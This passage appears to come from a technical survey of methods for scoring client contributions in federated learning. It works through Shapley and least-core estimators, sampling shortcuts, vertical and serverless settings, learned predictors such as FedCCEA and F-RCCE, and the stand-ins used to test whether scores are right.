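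Experiments don't settle whether the Shapley value or the least core is better. Yan and Procaccia scored training records with both rules, removed the highest scorers and retrained. Accuracy fell further when the scores came from the least core. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the tests and confirmed this, but the Shapley value was equal or better at finding mislabelled records. They also doubt that either set of scores is suitable for setting payments, because most scores are close to zero and a second run can reorder many of them. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024), the least core was better at finding critical data in housing and diabetes records, and the Shapley value was better in chatbot ratings. The newest comparison, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor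 Games* (2026), favours a variant of the least core in nearly every test. All of these tests scored single records, so they are weak evidence about a federation of ten hospitals.

### The cost of exact scores

Both rules need the utility of every coalition, and c clients form 2^c − 1 of them. That means training seven models for three clients, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. If each training run takes an hour and they run one at a time, ten clients need about six weeks and twenty need about 120 years. Each of the ten clients would take part in 512 runs, only one of which produces a model the federation would use. Using the formula over orders directly would be worse, since ten clients can join in 3,628,800 orders. Exact scores are therefore realistic only for a handful of clients or for models that train in seconds.

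Servers get around this by sampling coalitions or reconstructing coalition models from updates they already have, which the next section covers. For the least core, Yan and Procaccia prove that the necessary sample grows in proportion to the number of clients. If up to a tenth of the coalitions may exceed the permitted shortfall, their bound is roughly 100 samples per client, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For 100 clients, that is far fewer than the total number of coalitions, but ten clients form only 1,023 coalitions, so sampling saves nothing. They also prove that the nucleolus needs exponentially many coalitions even with sampling.

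An approximation may also lose the properties that justify using the Shapley value. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), for example, groups clients into clusters to save computation. A null player still scores exactly zero, but equal clients are guaranteed equal scores only within the same cluster, and the scores add up only approximately to the utility of the full group.

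## Estimating the Shapley value at a bearable cost

Exact Shapley values for ten clients take 1,023 training runs, one for each coalition. A server can avoid nearly all of this work by building the coalitions' models from updates it already has, trying only some of the orders in which clients could join, and skipping steps that would hardly change the scores. Each shortcut adds some error to the scores.

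### Building coalition models from stored updates

All clients in a round start from the same model w, so the server can combine any subset of their updates and get a working model. For coalition S, it computes

w_S = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n_S) · uᵢ

where the sum runs over the members of S and n_S is their total number of records. In the FedAvg example, the coalition of B and C changes the parameter by 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.125. The server then tests w_S on its test set to get the coalition's utility. The clients do no extra work.

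Song, Tong and Wei (2019), in *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning*, proposed two versions of this reconstruction. In the multi-round version, the server reconstructs and tests every coalition's model in every round, computes Shapley values for that round, and adds up each client's values at the end. In the one-round version, the server waits until training is over, applies each coalition's updates from all rounds to the initial model, and computes the Shapley values once. With ten clients and 100 rounds, the multi-round version takes 102,400 model tests and the one-round version takes 1,024, including tests of the model with no updates applied. At one second per test, that is about 28 hours versus 17 minutes.

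The one-round version needs less computation but has a larger error. C computed its update in round 50 from a shared model that A and B had helped to train. The one-round version applies this update to a model that it treats as C's work alone, where the update may have a quite different effect. The multi-round version starts every coalition from the real shared model, so this mismatch doesn't build up. But its scores, like marginal loss measured round by round, don't measure how much worse the model would be if a client had never joined. Liu and colleagues tried both schedules with their estimator, GTG-Shapley. Scoring once at the end ran two to three times as fast as a comparable version that scored every round, but it was the least accurate of the four variants they tested.

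With ten clients, testing the reconstructed models took about 98.5 percent of the multi-round version's running time, so the other shortcuts aim to test fewer models.

### Sampling joining orders

The server can estimate the Shapley value by drawing joining orders at random and averaging each client's marginal contribution over them, instead of testing every coalition. One order of ten clients takes at most ten tests, and the average gets closer to the Shapley value as the server draws more orders.

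Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, give a bound on how many orders are enough. For m clients, scores within ε of the true values with probability 1 − δ require

orders = (2r² / ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

where r is the range of the utility. Suppose a server wants ten scores within one point of accuracy with 95 percent confidence, and accuracy can lie anywhere between 0 and 100 points. It needs about 120,000 orders, or 1.2 million tests per round, when testing all the coalitions takes 1,024. Even if accuracy in that round can only vary within ten points, the bound is about 12,000 tests. With 30 clients the comparison reverses, since there are more than a billion coalitions and the bound is about 4.3 million tests. The bound covers the worst case, so in practice servers draw far fewer orders and stop when the estimates settle, without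 a guarantee.

For large groups, Wang and colleagues also describe group testing. The server tests randomly chosen coalitions and uses the results to estimate the differences between clients' scores. It then estimates one client's score directly and calculates the others from it and the differences. The number of tests grows with (log m)², compared with m · log m for sampling orders. They recommend sampling orders when few clients take part in each round, and used that method in their own experiments.

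### GTG-Shapley step by step

GTG-Shapley combines reconstruction and sampling with rules for skipping tests. After each round, the server does the following:

1. It tests the shared model from before the round and the new one. If their utilities differ by no more than a threshold, every client scores zero for the round and the server tests nothing else.
2. Otherwise it draws a joining order. The first few positions rotate through the clients in a fixed pattern, and the rest are random.
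3. It adds the clients one at a time, reconstructs and tests the model of each coalition, and credits each client with the change in utility.
4. Once a coalition's utility is close enough to the new shared model's, it credits the remaining clients in that order with zero and leaves their models untested.
5. It averages the credits over all orders so far, and stops drawing orders when the averages differ by less than about 5 percent from the previous ten estimates.

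At the end of training, a client's score is the sum of its scores over all rounds.

Step 2 rotates the order so that each client gets a turn at going first, because the first clients in an order get most of the credit. In the accuracy table, A adds 60 points if it joins first but only 10 if it joins last. Without rotation, a client has a 35 percent chance of never going first in ten random orders of ten clients, which would lower its score for no good reason.

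Step 4 slightly lowers the scores of clients whose data overlap with others'. Suppose the server stops when fewer than three points remain to be gained. In the orders A, C, B and C, A, B, it stops at 78 points, so B gets no credit for the 2 points it would have added. Averaged over all six orders, B's score falls from 26.3 to 25.7.

Step 1 can cause a larger error. If one client's update raises accuracy by five points and another's lowers it by five, the shared model hardly changes, so the server skips the round and both clients score zero. If malicious clients are likely, the threshold for skipping a round should be very low.

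Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley with ten clients on MNIST, dividing the images in five ways: equal shares, different mixes of digits, different dataset sizes, wrong labels on up to 20 percent of a client's images, and up to 20 percent noise added to the images. They computed exact values by retraining every coalition and compared GTG-Shapley with five other approximations. With equal shares, it was 7.4 times as fast as the next fastest, a multi-round method that skips late rounds but tests every coalition in the rounds it keeps. Its scores were about level with the best of the other approximations when shares were equal, and the closest to the exact values in the other four settings.

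The distance from the exact scores stayed below 0.01 except when clients had different mixes of digits, which is the case that matters most for a client like C. Even that test was fairly mild, because no client held a digit that the others lacked. Two clients shared each pair of main digits, which made up 80 percent of their images, and the rest of their images covered all the other digits.

Each skipping rule helped. Skipping whole rounds made the algorithm 17 percent more efficient with different mixes of digits and up to three times as fast with noisy images. Rotating the first positions improved accuracy, in most cases by orders of magnitude. However, MNIST models are small and quick to test. *Rewarding the Heroes* argues that even truncated sampling needs thousands of evaluations for stable scores, too many to run within a round. The section on testing scores covers independent comparisons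 of these estimators and how much their scores vary between runs.

### When only some clients take part in a round

So far, every client has sent an update in every round. If the server selects only some of them, it has no updates from the others and can't reconstruct any coalition that includes them. Wang and colleagues' federated Shapley value divides each round's gain among the selected clients by their Shapley values and gives the others zero. A client's final score is its sum over all rounds, and all clients' scores add up to the final model's utility.

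Wang and colleagues tested the federated Shapley value on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. In one experiment, 20 clients had some wrong labels. The federated Shapley value and marginal loss measured round by round were about equally good at finding these clients when all clients had similar data, and the Shapley value was better when the data were uneven. The researchers also tried dropping the lowest-scoring clients and retraining. On MNIST with uneven data, marginal loss did better when the server dropped only a small share of clients. Both measures did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

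Scores from early rounds tend to dominate the total because a model improves fastest at the beginning. Dividing each round's scores by their overall size before adding them made clients with wrong labels much easier to find. However, the scores no longer add up to the model's utility, so this change is better suited to finding bad data than to dividing a budget.

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* that the zeros cause a worse problem when scores decide payments. They gave two of ten clients identical data, trained for ten rounds with three randomly chosen clients in each, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In 65 percent of the runs, one of the identical clients scored less than half as much as the other.

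Chance explains most of this. Each client takes part in three of the ten rounds on average, but the server selects exactly one of the two in 47 percent of rounds, so the difference between their numbers of rounds has a standard deviation of about 2.2. One client may easily take part four times and the other twice. Their expected scores are equal, but a federation trains only once, so their actual scores can differ. Over 100 rounds, each client is selected 30 times on average and the standard deviation of the difference is 6.8, so the gap shrinks relative to the number of selections. The relative gap in scores shrinks more slowly, because being selected in one of the first rounds adds more to a score than several later selections.

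### Filling in the missing utilities

Fan and colleagues fix this by estimating what the unselected clients would have added. Their method, ComFedSV (completed federated Shapley value), uses a table with one row per round and one column per coalition. With ten clients and three selected per round, the server can normally fill in only 8 of the 1,024 entries in a row, those for coalitions that include no unselected clients.

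The server can estimate the missing utilities because the table is repetitive. Clients with similar data produce similar columns, and the same coalition has similar utilities in neighbouring rounds. Recommender systems use similar patterns to predict how a viewer would rate a film from other viewers' ratings. The server assigns a short list of numbers, w_t, to each round t and another, h_S, to each coalition S, choosing them so that the dot product w_t · h_S is close to every utility it has measured. It then uses the same product to fill the gaps and computes Shapley values from the completed table.

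The server must include all clients in at least one round, or it would have no evidence about coalitions of more than three clients. In this example, the full round uses as much communication as four ordinary ones. It is also the server's only evidence about the 848 of the 1,024 coalitions that have four or more members. If the full round comes first, as Fan and colleagues assume for convenience, the server measures those coalitions on a barely trained model. It could repeat the full round later in training to check the estimates.

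They prove that if the estimated entries for any coalition are off by at most δ, summed over all rounds, the scores of two identical clients differ by at most 4δ/c, where c is the number of clients. Their theory that a short list of numbers is enough covers only well-behaved loss functions, which excludes neural networks. In their experiments, though, the tables for two kinds of neural network were also highly repetitive. ComFedSV gave identical clients more similar scores than the federated Shapley value did on all four datasets they tested. For larger federations, they fill in only the coalitions that occur in a sample of joining orders, since a full table for 30 clients would have about a billion columns.

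### Comparing updates instead of testing models

A server without a test set can use the cosine-gradient Shapley value of Xu, Lyu and colleagues. The utility of coalition S is the cosine between its combined update and the combined update of all clients, as defined in the section on utility games. Computing this Shapley value still takes one comparison for every coalition. *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023) describes a shortcut that replaces it with one cosine per client, between the client's own update and the combined update of all clients.

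The table compares the two, as shares of the total, for the two-parameter updates from the section on individual evaluation. It also lists the Shapley values from the accuracy table.

| Client | Shapley value of accuracy | Shapley value of cosine similarity | One cosine per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 45% | 40% |
| B | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| C | 23% | 15% | 19% |

The shortcut moves B ahead of A, and both cosine measures give C less credit than accuracy does, because the combined update mostly reflects the largest clients.

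Long updates can also distort the result. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors it compares, but the server adds up the updates first, and a long one pulls the sum towards itself. If C multiplied its update by ten, its similarity to the combined update would rise from 0.45 to 0.95. The shortcut's error bound assumes that all updates have the same length, so a server using the shortcut should rescale them before combining them.

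In *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, Kuznetsov and Wang (2026) tested the cosine-gradient value on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 or 50 of which systematically mislabelled their images. The method gave some mislabelling clients high weights, including the highest of all, and gave many honest clients almost no weight.

Their alternative, the trajectory Shapley value, replaces the combined update with a reference that the server computes itself. In each round the server trains the shared model on a small validation set, for as many steps as a client takes, and gets a reference update, u₀. The utility of a coalition with average update u_S is

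v(S) = 1 / (1 + ‖u_S − u₀‖² / ‖u₀‖²)

A coalition that matches the reference scores 1, and an empty coalition scores ½. The server only measures distances between updates, so it doesn't have to test any coalition models. It estimates the Shapley values from 20 random orders per round, adds them up over the rounds, sets negative totals to zero, and uses the results as aggregation weights.

The scores depend on the validation set, as they did for FLTrust. With the earlier example's reference of (0.3, 0.4), which comes from data that lack C's class, A, B and C score 0.26, 0.18 and −0.41, and C would have no weight. With the reference of (−0.3, 0.4), which comes from data that include many examples of the class, they score 0.06, 0.12 and 0.26, and C ranks first. C's update on its own is too long to match the second reference well and scores slightly less than an empty coalition. C ranks first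 only because the Shapley value also counts how much its update improves the averages of the other clients' updates.

In the experiments, the server had 500 validation images and selected ten clients in each of 500 rounds. When 20 of the 100 clients mislabelled their data, all 20 ended with zero weight, and the method still suppressed the mislabelling clients when there were 50. In both cases, it reached higher accuracy than FedAvg, marginal loss and the cosine-gradient value. But many honest clients with uneven data also ended with zero weight. Kuznetsov and Wang did not compare the method with GTG-Shapley, which uses the same kind of validation set.

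### Owen sampling

Random joining orders are not the only way to sample. In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed that the Shapley value is also an average over probabilities. Let every other client join a coalition independently with probability q, and let e(q) be what client i then adds on average. Its Shapley value is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ e(q) dq

For B in the accuracy table,

e(q) = 50(1−q)² + 54q(1−q) + 2q²

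The first term is for an empty coalition, the second for A or C alone (4 + 50), and the last for both. Averaging the sum over all q from 0 to 1 gives 26.3, as before. An estimator picks a few values of q and draws random coalitions at each, so it covers both small and large coalitions.

*Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2025) combines this with an early stopping rule like GTG-Shapley's. Its system, FedOwen, uses two probabilities, 0.5 and 1. Two can be enough if they are well placed. At 0.5 and 1, the formula for B gives 26.5 and 2, an average of 14.3, which is too low because a probability of 1 covers only the full group. At 0.25 and 0.75 it gives 38.4 and 14.4, an average of 26.4, which is almost exactly right. The midpoints of equal intervals are therefore a better choice.

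The FedOwen paper tested its method with 100 clients on five image datasets and gave every method the same number of model tests per round. It used the scores to decide which clients to train with and how to weight them. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 23 percent in the accuracy of the final model, not in the accuracy of the scores. Over 30 settings, the final accuracy ranged from 0.3 points lower to 4.2 points higher than with plain sampling of joining orders.

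*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) measures the error in the scores themselves in a small test with eight data owners, each holding 100 records on used-car prices. The average error was 1.7 percent for Owen sampling and 2.2 percent for random orders, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the difference is somewhat uncertain. Two other sampling schemes had errors of 2.5 and 5.6 percent, and a regression-based estimator had 11 percent. Owen sampling therefore looks like a modest improvement that needs no extra computation, as long as the probabilities are well chosen.

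### Networks without a server

In peer-to-peer federated learning, clients send their models directly to their neighbours in a network, and each client averages the models it receives with its own. No one holds all the updates, and a client's influence spreads beyond its neighbours because they pass on averages that include its model.

An earlier method, DICE, follows this influence along every path through the network. Doing so over four steps took up to 51.5 times the normal traffic in tests by Anada, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP-Shapley*. Their method sends scores through the network instead of models:

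1. Each client sends its neighbours its model from before and after local training.
2. Each client computes Shapley values for itself and its neighbours in that round. To leave a neighbour out of a coalition, it uses that neighbour's model from before training, so that work from earlier rounds doesn't count again.
3. It sends these few numbers to a coordinator, which never receives any models.
4. The coordinator averages the scores from earlier rounds with the same weights that the clients used to average their models, then adds the new ones.

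Suppose A, B and C are connected in a line, with B in the middle, and A has earned 4 points towards B's model. If C then averages its own model equally with B's, A gets 2 points towards C's model, although A and C never exchanged anything.

The method uses at most twice the normal traffic, because each client sends two models instead of one. Compressing the difference between the two models can reduce this to as little as 1.13 times the normal traffic. The computation grows quickly with the number of neighbours. A client with four neighbours tests 36 models per round, and one with ten tests 2,058. Using marginal loss in step 2 reduces these counts to 9 and 21.

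With eight clients on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between TRIP-Shapley's scores and exact ones was above 0.5 for all five ways of dividing the data. On FashionMNIST, the correlation was about zero for two of the five, partly because the clients contributed almost equally, so small errors changed their ranking. With 25 clients, it was 0.35 or lower in three of the four settings, though Anada and colleagues had to estimate the reference scores from only four joining orders.

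All clients also need the same test set. When each client used one that resembled its own data, the correlation for uneven data on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.81 to 0.07. The coordinator must be honest too, which may be hard to arrange for organisations that chose a network without a server because there is no party they all trust.

### Clients with different features of the same people

Reconstruction doesn't work in vertical federated learning, where clients hold different features of the same records. Suppose the bank from the first section wants to predict which of the customers it shares with the retailer will default on a loan. *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual exchange. The retailer's local model turns each customer's purchases into a few numbers, which the retailer sends to the bank. The bank combines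 them with the output of its own local model to make a prediction, compares the prediction with the label, and returns the gradient, which the retailer uses to adjust its model. The two local models have different inputs and parameters, so the server can't average them.

Some methods use what the parties already exchange. According to Cui and colleagues, VerFedSV computes Shapley values from the numbers that clients send at several points during training, and DIG-FL estimates them without retraining in both vertical and horizontal federations. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), an earlier survey, notes that researchers have studied data valuation much less in vertical federations than in horizontal ones.

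A server must first decide whether to score single features or whole clients. Scoring features shows what drives a prediction, which a bank may have to explain to a customer. But it can reveal sensitive information, since the bank would learn which of the retailer's columns predict default. One scheme that Cui and colleagues describe therefore scores each of one party's features separately but gives all of the other party's features a single score. Grouping also leaves fewer combinations to test. With three features at the bank and five at the retailer, there are 255 combinations, but only 15 if the retailer's features count as one.

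Grouping also helps when scores determine payments, because adding up separate feature scores can reward a client for storing the same information twice. Suppose the bank has one column and the retailer has two exact copies of it, and any one of the three gives the model its full 60 points. Scoring the columns separately gives each one 20 points, so the retailer gets 40 and the bank gets 20. Scoring the clients as wholes gives them 30 each.

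Cui and colleagues report that Han and colleagues make a related point about features that are correlated across clients. Han and colleagues' method, FedValue, scores each client as a whole without training a model. It measures how much a client's columns reveal about the labels beyond what the columns of the bank and the clients before it in the joining order already reveal, then averages this over all orders. Because FedValue measures information rather than accuracy, a client can score well for a pattern that the bank's model is too simple to use.

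## Empirical methods: learning to predict contributions from trial runs

All the Shapley estimators described so far compute the utilities of many coalitions, even if they skip some. Empirical methods replace most of that work with predictions from a model that the server fits to a limited number of trial runs.

### From trials to scores

Suppose A, B and C take part in four short trials and use only some of their records each time. The figures are invented.

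| Trial | Records from A | Records from B | Records from C | Points of accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 30 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 42 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 38 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |

The simplest predictor multiplies each client's number of records by a weight and adds up the results. Trial 2 differs from trial 1 only in 2,000 extra records from A, which add 12 points, so A's weight is 6 points per thousand records. In the same way, B's weight is 8 and C's is 20. These weights also reproduce trial 1, since 12 + 8 + 10 = 30.

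A client's score is its weight times the number of records it supplies. When the clients supply all their data, A scores 36, B 24 and C 20. If A supplies only 2,000 records in a later round, it scores 12 for that round, which the server can calculate without a new trial. With a utility game, the server would have to measure the coalitions again for every new combination of record counts.

The weights are reliable only near the amounts that the trials covered. This predictor gives 36 points for A alone, whereas the accuracy table for the three clients gave 60. All four trials included every client, so they don't show what happens when one is absent.

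### FedCCEA step by step

Shyn, Kim and Kim (2021), in *FedCCEA*, turned this idea into a method for neural networks. It has two parts, a simulator that produces the trials and an evaluator that learns from them:

1. In each round of a simulated training run, every client draws a random share of its data, anywhere from none to all, and trains on that.
2. The server combines the updates with FedAvg, tests the new model, and stores the accuracy with the amounts of data used. It divides these amounts by the average size of a client's dataset.
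3. The server starts again from a new model and repeats the run. With 100 runs of 50 rounds, it collects 5,000 accuracies.
4. It fits a small neural network that predicts the accuracy in a given round. The input lists every client's amount in every round up to that point, with zeros for later rounds, because accuracy in round 10 also depends on the nine rounds before it.
5. The network's first layer multiplies each client's amount by a weight and adds up the products for each round. The weights are the same in every round. The later layers turn the 50 sums into one accuracy, so they can learn, for instance, that early rounds matter more.
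6. The server discards everything except the first-layer weights, which it treats as measures of data quality. A client's score is its amount of data times its weight.

Because the first layer adds the clients' products together, the network treats their data as interchangeable at a fixed rate. In the accuracy table, A alone does better than B alone, and B better than C. If a larger sum means higher accuracy, A must have the largest product and C the smallest, so A and B together should beat A and C. But in the table, A and B reach 64 points, while A and C reach 78. The network can't learn that B's data are redundant next to A's while C's are not, however many trials the server runs.

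FedCCEA also sets negative weights to zero, so a client that damages the model can't score below one that merely adds nothing.

### What the FedCCEA experiments show

Shyn and colleagues tested the method with 20 clients on MNIST and EMNIST. In the hardest setting, each client held only two of MNIST's ten digits or five of EMNIST's 62 classes. They compared it with leave-one-out and with a Shapley estimate from sampled joining orders.

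One test dropped every client with a score of zero or less and retrained the model. On MNIST, the Shapley estimate dropped 11 clients, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 74.3%. Leave-one-out dropped one client, and accuracy fell to 85.3%. FedCCEA gave no client a score of zero or less, so accuracy stayed at 85.6%. This comparison is hardly fair, since giving every client the same positive score would have produced the same result as FedCCEA.

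Removing clients in order of score is a more useful test. When the clients with the lowest FedCCEA scores were removed first, accuracy held up until about 40 percent of clients were gone. It fell sharply when the highest scorers were removed first. On MNIST, this pattern was partly reversed for the two other methods. FedCCEA's result held when clients used random amounts of data in each round. The test doesn't show how close FedCCEA's scores are to exact Shapley values, which would have taken over a million training runs to compute.

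The close match between the network's predicted and real accuracies is weak evidence that its weights reflect data quality, though Shyn and colleagues also cite it as support. Accuracy climbs steadily during training, so a predictor that knew only the round number might do almost as well, and its client weights would not measure data quality at all.

With 64 clients, one simulated run of FedCCEA took 39 seconds, compared with 569 for the Shapley estimate and 584 for leave-one-out. But the accuracy tests used 100 runs, which would take about 64 minutes, while the other two methods finish in under ten. With four clients, FedCCEA would need 15 minutes instead of 40 seconds.

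Clients do most of this work. With 20 clients, 100 runs of 50 rounds require 100,000 local training runs, each using half of the client's data on average. Retraining without each client in turn requires 19,000. FedCCEA saves computation only compared with retraining every coalition. Its number of runs does not have to double with each new client, but a larger federation has more weights to learn and probably needs more trials.

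Shi and colleagues consider FedCCEA limited to simple tasks because its predictor is a very simple network. The computation needed for the trials seems a more serious limit. The predictor's inputs are amounts of data, so it stays the same size whether the clients train a digit classifier or a large language model, but training a large language model 100 times to score its contributors would be impractical.

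### A learned gatekeeper for updates

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation for Horizontal Federated Learning*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. They adapted it from *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which scores single training records. Their method, F-RCCE, adds an evaluator network to the server. In each round:

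1. The evaluator reads the clients' updates and gives each one a probability between 0 and 1.
2. The server includes or discards each update at random, according to its probability, and averages the ones it included.
3. It tests the new model on a validation set and compares the loss with the average of recent rounds.
4. If the loss is lower than that average, the evaluator raises the probabilities of the included updates and lowers those of the discarded ones. If the loss is higher, it does the opposite.

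A client's score is the rescaled sum of its probabilities over all rounds. If the server draws A and C and the loss falls from a recent average of 0.60 to 0.50, the probabilities of both rise, even if only C's update helped. B's probability falls, although B had no effect on the result. Such errors average out only over many rounds. The published reward formula also subtracts the recent average from the new loss. Maximizing that would favour harmful updates, so an implementation has to reverse the sign.

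The tests used a logistic regression model to classify 5,572 text messages as spam or normal. Zhao and colleagues divided 5,000 of them unevenly among 50 clients and kept 572 as the validation set. After 1,000 rounds they froze the evaluator and retrained the model, leaving out 30 percent of the updates in every round. The model learned more slowly than usual without the highest-scoring updates and did slightly better without the lowest-scoring ones. Removing updates by their leave-one-out scores made little difference either way, including when a fifth of the messages had lost a fifth of their words. The same validation messages were used to train the evaluator and measure the improvement, which makes the method look better than it is.

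| Clients | Leave-one-out, seconds | F-RCCE, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 249.5 | 62.6 |
| 300 | 699.6 | 64.2 |
| 500 | 1,135.9 | 66.9 |

F-RCCE's running time barely grows with the number of clients because it trains only once. But that training takes 1,000 rounds, compared with 50 for each leave-one-out run. With 100 clients, F-RCCE needs 100,000 local training runs and leave-one-out needs 495,000. With ten clients, F-RCCE needs 10,000 and leave-one-out needs 4,500. The two methods break even at about 20 clients, and most cross-silo federations that would want such scores have about that many or fewer.

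Another difficulty is that the evaluator grows with the model being trained. The spam model had only a few hundred parameters, so the evaluator could take whole updates as input. For a model with a million parameters, an evaluator whose first layer has 100 units would need 100 million weights in that layer alone.

Later work with reinforcement learning mostly learns to make decisions about clients without scoring their contributions. The agent in *FedDRL* (2022) sets each client's aggregation weight. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) describes FAVOR, which picks the clients with the highest predicted long-run reward. It makes these predictions from compressed versions of the clients' models, which avoids the problem of input size. *Federated Client Selection under Partial Visibility* (2026) continues this line of work for servers that can observe only some of the clients. Such predictions estimate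 what a client would add from now on, so they are useful for selecting clients but a poor basis for paying them for earlier rounds.

### Predictors inside Shapley estimates

A server can also measure the utilities of some coalitions, fit a model to predict the rest, and then apply the ordinary Shapley formula, as *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) proposed. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025) writes the predictor as h(g(S)), where g turns a coalition S into a few descriptive features and h turns these into a utility. Methods differ mainly in their choice of g.

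*DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025) represents each coalition by its pooled data and predicts its utility with a Gaussian process. This model estimates an unknown utility from the known utilities of similar coalitions and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. If clients A and B hold similar data, measuring the utility of A and C together also gives a good idea of the utility of B and C together. The server can then use further training runs on the coalitions that would reduce the uncertainty most.

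On CIFAR-10 with eight data owners, DUPRE trained models for 100 coalitions and predicted the utilities of the rest. Its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the exact Shapley values and took 5,893 seconds to compute, compared with 12,458 seconds for training a model for every coalition. A neural network whose only input was which owners were present, as in the earlier approach, had a correlation of 0.61. On housing prices, DUPRE's correlation was 0.78. On film reviews with 20 owners, its lead over the neural network was smaller, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.65.

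A saving of about half is modest, and Pham and colleagues warn that the predictions may fail on some datasets. DUPRE is also not currently federated, because the owners give their data to a mediator, which needs the data to train the models and compare the coalitions.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) computes the Shapley values of a fitted predictor, then uses sampled coalitions to estimate the predictor's errors and correct the scores for them. The toy predictor above has B adding 24 points to every coalition. B actually adds 50, 27 and 2 points on average at the three coalition sizes, so the errors are 26, 3 and −22, which average 2.3. Adding this to 24 gives 26.3, B's exact Shapley value.

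A more accurate predictor leaves smaller errors, so the correction needs fewer samples. Witter and colleagues use decision trees and keep the estimate unbiased by correcting each predictor with samples it was not trained on. At best, their error was 11 times lower than that of sampling joining orders. They did not design the method for federations, but it could work with any reconstructed coalition models.

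For large models, trials have to take less computation. *FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) scores clients that supply text collections, prompts or small add-on modules to an existing language model, so a trial only requires assembling the pieces and testing them. A linear predictor uses features such as overlap with other clients and the scarcity of a client's subject to estimate what the client would add to a coalition. The server measures the real value when the estimate is uncertain, the client looks suspicious or its payment is close to a cutoff, and sometimes at random. Since the predictor works from features instead of identities, it can estimate the value of a client that has not been in any trial, whereas FedCCEA has no weight for a newcomer until the server runs new trials.

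In an experiment with 100 clients, some of them dishonest, the system used 351 coalition tests, and the clients it selected reached 55.0% accuracy on a fact-checking task. A standard Shapley estimate with the same number of tests reached 7.5%, because it included harmful clients. Giving every client an equal score reached 51.7% with no tests. The system also penalizes suspected copies and poisoned contributions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its 3.3-point gain over equal scores came from the predictor.

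Other methods don't require clients to run the trials. In *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022), each owner shares a small part of its data beforehand, and the buyer runs the trials on subsets of that pool. *Intrinsic Training Signals for Federated Learning Aggregation* (2025) uses a public image collection instead. It trains five clients and one centralized model, then finds the client weights that bring the combined updates closest to the centralized result. Both methods assume that results from a small sample or public images also hold for the private data.

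### A family or a remainder

Shi and colleagues present empirical methods as alternatives to theory-based ones, which defines the family by its lack of a theoretical basis. Shyn and colleagues also call reinforcement-learning valuation empirical, so F-RCCE would qualify too, although it has little in common with FedCCEA, which predicts accuracy from amounts of data and does not use updates. F-RCCE does use updates, but it does not predict accuracy.

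An empirical method that fits a predictor can still compute a semivalue of a utility game if its trials include or exclude whole clients. For example, suppose the server uses least squares to fit a linear predictor with a constant term to all eight coalitions in the accuracy table. The weights are 35.5 for A, 26.5 for B and 18.5 for C, which are exactly their Banzhaf values.

"Empirical" is best treated as a label for methods that fit no other category. In Chen and colleagues' three-part description, a learned predictor is a shortcut that a server can combine with any sharing rule. For clients, the important distinction is whether the server applies a known rule to the predictions, as DUPRE does, or takes the score from the predictor's own parameters, as FedCCEA does. Scores taken from parameters are not guaranteed to be equal for identical clients, to be zero for a useless client, or to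 add up to the model's accuracy. If the server pays clients by such scores, it has no principle to cite when one of them objects.

In either case, the server should hold back some trials and compare the predicted results with the real ones, as Pham and colleagues recommend. For a method like FedCCEA, it should compare trials from the same round, because accuracy normally rises during training and can make a predictor look good even if it has learned nothing about the clients.

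## Testing whether the scores are right

A server can't check a contribution score against a measured value, as it can with a predicted accuracy, because no measurement gives a client's true contribution. Chen and colleagues consider the ground truth unobtainable in practice, and Anada and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted one. Researchers therefore compare scores with a stand-in, usually exact Shapley values, dataset sizes, or the drop in accuracy when the highest-scoring clients are removed. Different stand-ins can favour different methods, so a claim that a method is accurate means little unless the reader knows which stand-in was used.

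### What each stand-in takes for granted

Exact Shapley values, computed by retraining every coalition, are suitable for testing methods that estimate Shapley values. But treating them as the correct scores assumes that the Shapley value is the right sharing rule, that the test set resembles the model's intended use, and that one-client models deserve as much weight as large coalitions. Comparing other sharing rules against them also penalizes those rules for being different. For example, marginal loss ranks C first and the Shapley value ranks it last, so marginal loss would fail this test even if the server had computed it perfectly. The exact values are also noisy, since training the same coalition twice can give different accuracies.

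Comparing contribution scores with dataset sizes takes no extra computation, but it assumes that clients report their sizes honestly, that their data come from the same distribution, and that value grows in proportion to the number of records. The last assumption can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose one client has 9,000 records and another has 1,000 from the same distribution. The large client reaches 75 points alone, the small one reaches 60, and together they reach 76. Their Shapley values are 45.5 and 30.5, or about 60 and 40 percent of the total, while their shares of the records are 90 and 10 percent, so even a perfect Shapley estimator would look badly wrong if judged by dataset size.

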